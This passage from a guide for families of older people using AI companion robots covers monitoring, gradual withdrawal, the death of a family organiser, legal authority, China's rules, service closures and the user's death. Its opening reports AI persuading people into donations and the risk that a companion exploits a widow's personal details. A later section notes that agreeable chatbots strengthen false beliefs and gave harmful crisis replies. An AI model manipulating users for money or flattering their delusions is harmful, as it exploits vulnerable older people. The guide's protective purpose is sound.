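AI can also be very good at getting people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That AI was given the task of persuading people, so the finding doesn't mean that a companion will talk its user out of her savings. But if a company or a criminal gives a chatbot that task, her family should not count on her good sense to protect her. A companion would also have personal details to use, such as her faith, her worries and her grandchildren's names.

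Without tampering with the companion, a criminal who learns that a widow loves her robot could phone her, pretend to be the maker and tell her that it will stop working unless she pays today. The family can protect her by writing the real support number on the device and agreeing with her that she will never pay in response to a call or message. They can also pay the subscription from a card with a low limit and set up a bank alert for unusual payments. If a companion itself asks for gifts, donations or bank details, the family should stop using it that day and keep a copy of the messages.

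### Missed care and false beliefs

A companion can delay care if, for example, a man tells his robot about chest pain and feels that he has reported it. ElliQ can now offer the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, two-question tests for depression and anxiety, but a worrying score helps only if someone sees it. Broadbent and colleagues found that doctors were too busy to read daily reports from dozens of robots, so the company developed a weekly summary. Before relying on any such report, the family should find out who reads it and how soon they would act.

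It is safer to keep a separate list of the care that matters, such as appointments, prescriptions, meals and washing, and to check it in person. The family should treat missed care as urgent even if the person seems happy and talks to the companion only a little.

Chatbots that agree with their users are a particular risk for people with false beliefs. If a woman suspects that her neighbour is stealing from her, a sympathetic reply may strengthen the suspicion. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companion apps often gave inadequate or harmful replies to people in a mental health crisis. Warning signs include believing that the companion is sending secret messages, making new accusations against relatives, and reporting instructions that must be obeyed. Any of these is a reason to pause the companion and call a doctor. Confusion that develops within hours or days needs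 medical help the same day, because the cause may be an infection or a drug.

### A twelve-week monitoring plan

No study has tested the plan below. It uses five measures, taken over an ordinary week before the companion arrives and again in weeks 4, 8 and 12. A relative or care worker should ask the questions, with the user's agreement. The person asking needs to know how much she uses the companion, but not what she says to it.

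The example is about Doreen, an invented 82-year-old widow whose talking robot costs $59 a month. Contacts are visits, outings with other people and phone calls of at least five minutes. Mood is her PHQ-2 score, which runs from 0 to 6. Doctors usually follow up a score of 3 or more.

| Measure | Before | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 | Act if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contacts per week | 10 | 11 | 8 | 6 | They fall by 30% |
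| Sleep per night, in hours | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | It falls by an hour |
| Spending on the companion per month | $0 | $59 | $59 | $59 | It exceeds the agreed sum |
| Mood (higher is worse) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | It reaches 3 |
| Hours of use per day | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | They rise by half between checks |

Doreen's check at week 4 shows no problems. At week 8, her use of the robot has risen by two-thirds, but nothing else has reached its threshold. A rise in use alone is never a reason to take the robot away, so her daughter only asks what Doreen and the robot talk about and checks again two weeks later.

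By week 12, Doreen's contacts have fallen by 40%, she sleeps 1.2 hours less and her mood score has reached 3. Her daughter asks about these changes instead of assuming the robot caused them. She learns that the friend who drove Doreen to church has moved away, and that hip pain wakes Doreen at night. Doreen talks to the robot because she is awake and alone. She needs a doctor for her hip and her mood, and a lift to church. Doreen and her daughter also agree to keep the robot off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and her daughter repeats the five measures after two weeks.

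If Doreen's sleep and contact with other people recover, she can keep the robot. If she stays at home to talk to it even when she has a lift, or switches it back on every night, dependence is a more likely explanation and she should cut down.

The thresholds need adjusting for people who start with very little social contact. For a man with only two regular visitors, losing one is already serious. A person who was sleeping badly or depressed before using the companion needs a check every two weeks. After week 12, a check every three months is enough if nothing has changed.

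### Stopping gradually

Losing a companion can hurt users even if it never helped them. In New Zealand, people's depression scores rose after researchers took back the robotic seals. De Freitas and colleagues report that Replika's users described something like grief when the company removed a romantic feature from the app. Withdrawing a companion gradually may be easier on users, but this is untested.

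The companion's practical jobs have to go elsewhere first. A robot that reminds someone to take heart pills or sends an alert when she feels ill should stay on until another system works. The family should also arrange the extra human contact before reducing use, because an empty evening makes it harder to stop. Doreen's schedule might look like this:

| Week | Use of the robot | What replaces it |
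|---|---|---|
| 1 | None after 8 p.m. | Her daughter phones at 8:15 |
| 2 | Its own prompts off, or as few as the settings allow | A pill box with an alarm |
| 3 | One hour each afternoon | A lunch club on Tuesdays |
| 4 | One hour every other day | A neighbour visits on Fridays |
| 5 | Off, but still on its table | The same calls and visits |
| 6 | Packed away, if she agrees | The same calls and visits |

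If a week goes badly, Doreen can repeat it before moving on. The family should cancel the subscription only at the end, because an ElliQ must be returned within 45 days of cancelling. She may want to say goodbye to the robot, and nobody should laugh at her for it.

The family should switch a companion off at once, instead of taking six weeks, if it encourages self-harm, asks for money or invites the user to meet it, or if she is about to act dangerously on something it told her. Someone should stay with her that day and visit or phone every day for the next two weeks.

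After any withdrawal of the robot, a relative should check her mood each week for at least six weeks, the period over which the scores rose in New Zealand. If her score reaches 3, she should see a doctor, and if she talks about wanting to die, she needs help the same day. If she is only lonelier without the robot and can decide for herself, an hour with it each afternoon may be better than none.

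## Deciding who is responsible when the family organiser dies

In the example above, Doreen's daughter checks her mother's sleep, counts her phone calls, arranges a lift to church and rings at 8:15. If the daughter died, the robot would still greet Doreen the next morning, and nothing about it would show that the checks had stopped. No published study appears to have followed users after an organiser's death, so the evidence here comes from contracts, laws and the rules of public programmes.

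The risk that the organiser will die depends mostly on their age. A daughter of 60 might have about a 1% chance of dying in any one year and about a 5% chance over five years. For a sister of 82, those chances might be about 5% and 23%. A stroke or a long hospital stay would cause most of the same problems, so the chance that a family will need a plan is higher than these figures.

### What stops working

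If the organiser pays for the companion, it will probably keep working until a charge to their card fails. Banks close a dead customer's cards once they learn of the death, but the organiser may have paid for a year or two in advance, so the robot can stop long after the funeral. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) allow someone other than the user to buy the subscription but do not mention the payer's death or a failed card. Embodied's *Moxie Rental Program Agreement Terms and Conditions*, which cover a children's robot, place a customer who doesn't supply a valid card within five days in default, and the company then disables the robot remotely.

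ElliQ's renewal rules are also unclear. Under the 2023 terms, an annual plan becomes a monthly one when it ends. Under the June 2026 price list, *Choose your membership*, it renews for another full year. A relative taking over should get the renewal date and the length of the new term in writing. The monthly plan costs $120 a year more than the annual one, but it puts much less money at risk if something goes wrong.

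Warnings about the card may go to the dead organiser's email, and relatives may not be allowed to use the organiser's login. ElliQ's terms forbid users to transfer the account or lend anyone the password, even temporarily, without the company's written consent. A son who logs in with his dead sister's password is breaking these terms if they are read literally. The terms do not provide for a second administrator.

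Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), the account holder accepts the terms on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa under that account. If a daughter set up her mother's smart speaker under her own account, the agreement was therefore between the daughter and Amazon. An older service, described in Amazon's *Alexa Together is helping bridge the miles between families*, allowed up to 10 caregivers, and both the older person and the main caregiver could add others. That design is safer because one death doesn't shut everyone else out.

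An alert that reaches no one is more dangerous than a lost login. Skuler described to AARP a woman with sepsis who used ElliQ. If her contact had died, ElliQ's message would have gone to a phone nobody was checking. She might have waited for help instead of calling someone else, which would have left her worse off than with no alert at all. ElliQ's terms do not cover contacts who never reply.

Other services have the same weakness. Under ElderDial's *Terms of Service* (2026), a relative schedules AI phone calls to an older person and is notified by the company if the person doesn't answer. Amazon's *Add or Remove Emergency Contacts in Alexa Emergency Assist* states that a subscription is active only if the user has listed at least one emergency contact, but a dead daughter's number would presumably still count. However, a trained agent takes the call first and uses the contact as a backup.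 MiiCare's *Terms and Conditions* (2025), for a British home-monitoring device, distinguish the "VIP", whom the device monitors, from the "Subscriber", who sees the data and receives the alerts, so it is at least obvious whom the family has to replace.

An ElliQ user can add a new contact by voice, and the robot then asks whether she wants to send that person updates. Removing the organiser who died may take longer. In one care-coordination app, families have to ask the support team to remove a member, according to Connected Caregiver's *Managing Care Circle*. Whoever takes over should send a test alert and check that it reaches the right phone and no longer goes to the previous organiser's.

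Data sharing may continue after the organiser dies. ElliQ sends the primary contact updates on how the user slept and how she feels. If that contact was her daughter and the son-in-law keeps the daughter's phone, he may start to receive health information that the user agreed to share only with her daughter. She should decide again who receives it. The robot also stores memories and encourages people to stay in touch with their families, so it might suggest that she call her daughter, who has just died. Someone should help her tell the robot about the death or, if she prefers, ask it to forget the daughter's details.

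If the organiser was also making decisions for a user who lacked capacity, the settings stay as the organiser left them. Months may pass before anyone notices that no one has the authority to change them. A new decision-maker should start from the user's recorded wishes, not from the settings, which the organiser may have changed without asking the user.

The organiser's attention is the hardest thing to replace. A daughter knows that her mother whispers near the robot when it annoys her. She may also know that someone has to press a button on the base after a power cut before the robot works fully again, as ElliQ's *Recruiting Clients* explains. No contract makes anyone responsible for noticing such things. It makes sense to split that job between someone nearby who visits every week and someone who handles the account and can live anywhere.

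The user is also grieving for her daughter or friend, so poor sleep and missed meals may be unrelated to the companion. Someone should still take the five measures from the monitoring plan within two weeks of the death. All the earlier cautions about griefbots apply to one that imitates the dead organiser, and nobody should set one up to keep the routine going.

### Who has legal authority

A daughter's executor can deal with her bank account and contracts but gains no power over her mother. A brother who is the executor may cancel the card that pays for the robot, but that role does not give him the right to choose its settings. The law on powers of attorney determines who can make decisions for the mother.

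Washington State follows the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted. When an agent, the person whom a power of attorney authorises to act, dies, any successor named in the document takes over, normally with the same powers. If there is no other agent, the power of attorney ends. The mother can sign a new one if she still has the capacity to do so. Otherwise, a relative may have to ask a court to appoint a guardian for personal decisions or a conservator for money, and the court must consider less restrictive options first. Washington also lets close relatives consent to health care for someone who can't, but this probably doesn't cover a robot's data settings.

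In England, a lasting power of attorney can name replacement attorneys, who step in when the original attorney dies. If the document allows two attorneys to act separately, the survivor carries on alone. If they could act only together, the appointment normally ends for both unless the document names a replacement. Joan, the invented widow in Leeds, had named her daughter Ruth as her attorney. If Ruth had died in the last year of that example with no replacement, Joan's son could have made everyday choices in Joan's best interests while he cared for her. To manage her money, he would have needed the Court of Protection to make him her deputy. The court appoints deputies for welfare decisions much less often.

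Most American states, including Washington, have adopted the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which governs an executor's access to the dead organiser's own accounts. The executor can usually get a list of her communications, but can read them only if she consented, for example in her will or through a tool the provider offers. A choice she made through such a tool overrides her will.

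England has no equivalent law, so executors depend largely on each company's terms. Using a dead person's password without permission may breach those terms and could be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. But British data-protection law gives the mother, who is alive, a right to a copy of her own data. She or her attorney can ask for it without going through the daughter's account.

The next payment for a robot falls due long before court proceedings end. It is simpler to put the account in the user's own name from the start, pay with a low-limit card in her name, and name a successor in the power of attorney while she can still sign it.

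### Family, case manager or care worker

A public programme can solve some of these problems, because an agency doesn't die with the daughter. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can receive alerts | What remains after the organiser's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family only | The organiser or the user | Relatives and friends | Nobody has a duty to step in |
| New York, ElliQ | The state | The user's contacts, including a care manager if the user agrees | A funded robot and a local office |
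| Washington, ElliQ | Medicaid | The user's contacts | A funded robot and a case manager |
| South Korea, Hyodol | Often the government | The guardian and the local welfare centre | A welfare centre that still receives the data |

New York's programme keeps the robot running but does not guarantee that anyone will watch the alerts. A care manager can install the contact app and receive updates with the client's consent, but according to ElliQ's guide for New York agencies, care managers are not expected to monitor updates consistently or respond immediately. A widow whose contact is now a care manager instead of her daughter should know this.

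Case managers have too many clients to realistically monitor each one constantly, so an agency can't simply take over a daughter's role. NYC Aging (2026), the city's department for older residents, lists agencies with 56 to 72 clients per case manager in the first half of 2026, and an average of 939 people waiting for case management. With 65 clients, a case manager working 35 hours a week has about 32 minutes for each, including travel and paperwork. These figures cover case management in general, and case managers in other counties may have more time.

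In Washington, every ElliQ user in the Medicaid programme has a case manager. According to ElliQ's *Check your eligibility now*, clients provide no billing details and can return the robot through the maker or the case manager. But people in assisted living or an adult family home are not eligible. If a widow can't manage at home after her daughter dies and moves into either, she may lose her daughter, her home and the robot within a few weeks. Private customers can have a similar problem, because ElliQ's terms require written consent before anyone moves the robot to another address. Whoever arranges the move should ask about the robot beforehand.

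Washington's rules for emergency alarms are a good model for checking on contacts. Under Washington State DSHS's *Long-Term Care Manual* (2025), authorisations for these alarms do not renew automatically. At the next face-to-face assessment, the case manager has to confirm that the client still qualifies for and wants the alarm. The pages on alarms predate the state's coverage of ElliQ, but an agency could use the same visit to ask whether the companion's contacts are alive, reachable and still willing. This would take about a minute and would reveal a contact's death even if the family had told nobody.

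The alarms are also better than an AI companion in an emergency. Their help button connects the user to trained staff at a response centre, and the console has to keep working during a power failure. A widow who relied on ElliQ to reach her daughter in an emergency should get an alarm as soon as possible after the daughter dies.

South Korea's arrangement for Hyodol has a stronger backup but is also the most intrusive, because an official body learns about a person's mood, meals and sleep every day. Agencies should tell users who, if anyone, reads the data at night and at weekends.

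Some older people will reasonably refuse to let an agency see any of this. The agency can still help without receiving alerts, by keeping the names of two contacts and checking their details once or twice a year. This may not be enough for someone with no second relative or friend, and in that case a companion whose safety depends on alerts is a poor choice. A robotic cat needs no login or contact list, so if the organiser dies, little more is needed than someone else to change the batteries.

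### China's Interim Measures

China has gone further than the American programmes by giving companies duties towards older users and their emergency contacts. Its Interim Measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. The draft of 27 December 2025 covered "emotional interaction", as quoted in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026). The final version covers only "continuous" emotional interaction, according to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). An older person's daily companion would still fall within the narrower definition.

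According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide to the measures, Article 15 requires providers to give older users guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights.

Other articles apply to users of all ages. The service agreement must require users to provide necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If the company detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, or a major loss of property, it must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact. Companies must also tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them after every two hours of continuous use if they show signs of dependence, and let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation.

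These protections are useful but have the same gap as the commercial contracts. Latham & Watkins mention no duty to check that an emergency contact is still alive, or to find another if nobody answers. A provider could therefore promptly call a dead daughter's number and appear to have complied with the rule. A yearly message asking each contact to confirm their role would be an inexpensive improvement.

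The draft would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives, but the final measures appear to have dropped that ban. Latham & Watkins list a prohibition on virtual family members only among the protections for minors. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan also mentions the ban only for minors, and notes that the measures encourage companionship services for older people. So a company in China can apparently offer a bereaved mother an imitation of her daughter, although the general bans on emotional manipulation and on inducing dependence still apply. Any company planning to do so should check the Chinese text of Article 15, since these summaries may be incomplete.

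董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures protect vulnerable people too crudely because they use a single criterion to define vulnerable groups. 董 and 汪 propose also considering a person's mental condition. That would help a man of 58 with early dementia, who may need more protection than a healthy woman of 84.

The fines are modest, reaching up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, but authorities can also order a company to stop the service. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply to providers outside China. Jia and Long thought the draft's wording could include them, while Latham & Watkins thinks the final version probably doesn't.

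### When the maker closes the service

Even if a relative takes over as organiser, the robot still depends on the company's servers. ElliQ's terms allow Intuition Robotics to suspend or discontinue the service at any time without notice. They also limit the company's total liability to the fees the user paid in the previous three months, or one dollar if that is more. That limit is $177 for someone on the monthly plan and one dollar for a New Yorker whose robot is free. Consumer law may override some of these terms, but users can't rely on getting compensation.

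Intuition Robotics can also transfer the agreement to another firm without telling users. Its privacy policy does promise to notify them by email or a prominent notice if someone buys the company and its users' data, but the older adult is unlikely to see an email if the account uses the dead organiser's address.

Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a funding round failed. Moxie's conversations depended on the company's servers, so parents had to prepare their children to lose it. The company later released software that let owners run the robot from their own computers. A technically skilled parent might manage that, but an 84-year-old living alone probably could not. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026), on Longreads, recommends a long magazine article on whether such companions can last.

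China's measures require companies to notify users before ending a service, or to publish a notice promptly if they can't. Public agencies elsewhere can ask for more in their contracts, such as ninety days' notice, which would leave time for the gradual withdrawal described earlier. They could also require refunds, deletion of data and a copy of anything the user wants to keep. A private customer has less bargaining power but can keep a paper list of the robot's jobs, so that pill reminders aren't forgotten when the service ends.

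### When the user dies

A relative's power of attorney ends when the user dies. The user's executor, or a court-appointed administrator if there is no will, then has to deal with the contract and the data. In New York, the care manager works with the family to return the robot so that someone else can use it. The maker must first clear the previous user's data, so relatives shouldn't pass the robot straight to a neighbour.

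A private customer may have prepaid $936 for a two-year ElliQ plan. If she dies after three months, the remaining 21 months are worth $819. In ElliQ's terms, Intuition Robotics promises a good-faith refund of "some or all" of the unused fees when a user is no longer physically or mentally able to use the service. The terms do not mention death, but on its help pages the company promises to refund unused periods "if required" when "something happens". The executor should ask for the refund in writing.

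The help pages give 45 days to return the robot, but the 2023 terms give 30 days from the end of the subscription or from receipt of the return label, whichever is later. It is safer to return it within the 30 days or get a later date in writing. A family that pays the $1,500 late fee still doesn't own the robot.

Resetting the robot may not delete all of a user's data. Under the terms, users should arrange a factory reset with the support line before they return the robot. But the company keeps data on its servers for six years or more unless the user withdraws consent. The main text of the privacy policy does not mention a user's death or explain who could withdraw consent for her. A user who wants everything deleted should put that in writing now and name someone to request the deletion.

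Some families will want to keep the stories a parent told the robot. But she may have told it those stories because her children weren't listening, and the record may also include complaints about them or a friend's secrets. If she left no instructions, deleting the conversations is the more cautious choice, though it can't be undone. While she is alive, she could choose a few stories and record them for the family.

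Clara Xie, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to companion robots and the personal data they hold after the owner dies. "We don't know the answers," Xie told the Winnipeg Free Press (Sweatman, 2026, *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*). The study was still under way in October 2026. It should show what older people want, and companies could then build those preferences into the setup process.

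### A widow of 84 whose daughter dies

Irene is an invented 84-year-old widow in Spokane, Washington, with mild memory loss. Her daughter Paula bought her an ElliQ privately, on an annual plan that renews on 1 March. Paula pays by card and is both the primary contact and the agent under Irene's power of attorney. Her brother Martin lives in Denver. Paula dies suddenly on 9 February 2027.

The table shows what might happen with and without a plan. ElliQ's terms do not specify what happens after a failed payment, so the date the service stops is an assumption.

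| Date | Without a plan | With a one-page plan |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | The robot works as usual, and nobody thinks about it | Paula's husband calls Martin, who asks Irene's neighbour to visit that evening |
| 11 February | The robot suggests that Irene call Paula | The neighbour helps Irene tell the robot about Paula's death and make Martin her contact, and they send a test alert |
| 18 February | Irene tells the robot she has a fever, and the alert goes to Paula's phone | The alert reaches Martin, who phones Irene and arranges for her to see a doctor that day |
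| 1 March | The $588 renewal fails, and the warning goes to Paula's email | Irene's own card pays $59 for the month |
| 15 March | The company cancels the service, and Irene thinks she has broken the robot | Martin checks Irene's sleep, mood and contact with other people |
| 29 April | The 45 days for returning the robot run out, and a $1,500 charge may follow | Irene decides whether she still wants the robot |

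The fever matters far more than the money. In the version with a plan, Irene gets help because Martin has already tested the alert, but a fever on 10 February would have come before he tested it. Martin should therefore phone her every day until the alerts work. An emergency alarm with its own response centre would protect her better than either the calls or the alerts.

Even without a plan, Martin could fix most of this if he thought of it. Irene may well be able to choose a new contact and sign a new power of attorney despite her mild memory loss. But Martin is grieving too, and he may not know that the robot sends alerts.

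Paula and Irene could have written the plan together in an afternoon:

- **People.** Martin takes over the account and the alerts. The neighbour, who has a key, visits on the first day and then weekly. Both have agreed to this.
- **First day.** Paula's husband calls Martin. Martin phones Irene daily until a test alert has reached him.
- **Payment.** The plan renews on 1 March. Martin asks the company to switch it to monthly payments from Irene's low-limit card.
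- **Access.** The account is in Irene's name. The page gives the support number and what the company told Paula about changing the primary contact, with the date of the call. It contains no passwords.
- **Irene's wishes.** The robot may report a fall or illness, but not her mood or conversations. She wants the company to delete her data when she dies.
- **Authority.** The power of attorney names Martin as successor agent. The original is in Irene's desk, and he has a copy.
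- **If nobody can take over.** After a month, the neighbour asks the local aging office for help, and they withdraw the robot gradually if nobody can supervise it.

Martin, the neighbour and Paula's husband each need a copy of the plan so that they can find it after Paula dies. Every three months, Irene should send a test alert, and Paula should call Martin and the neighbour to confirm that they are still willing to help. If either has moved away or fallen ill, Paula and Irene can choose someone else while Paula can still explain the job.
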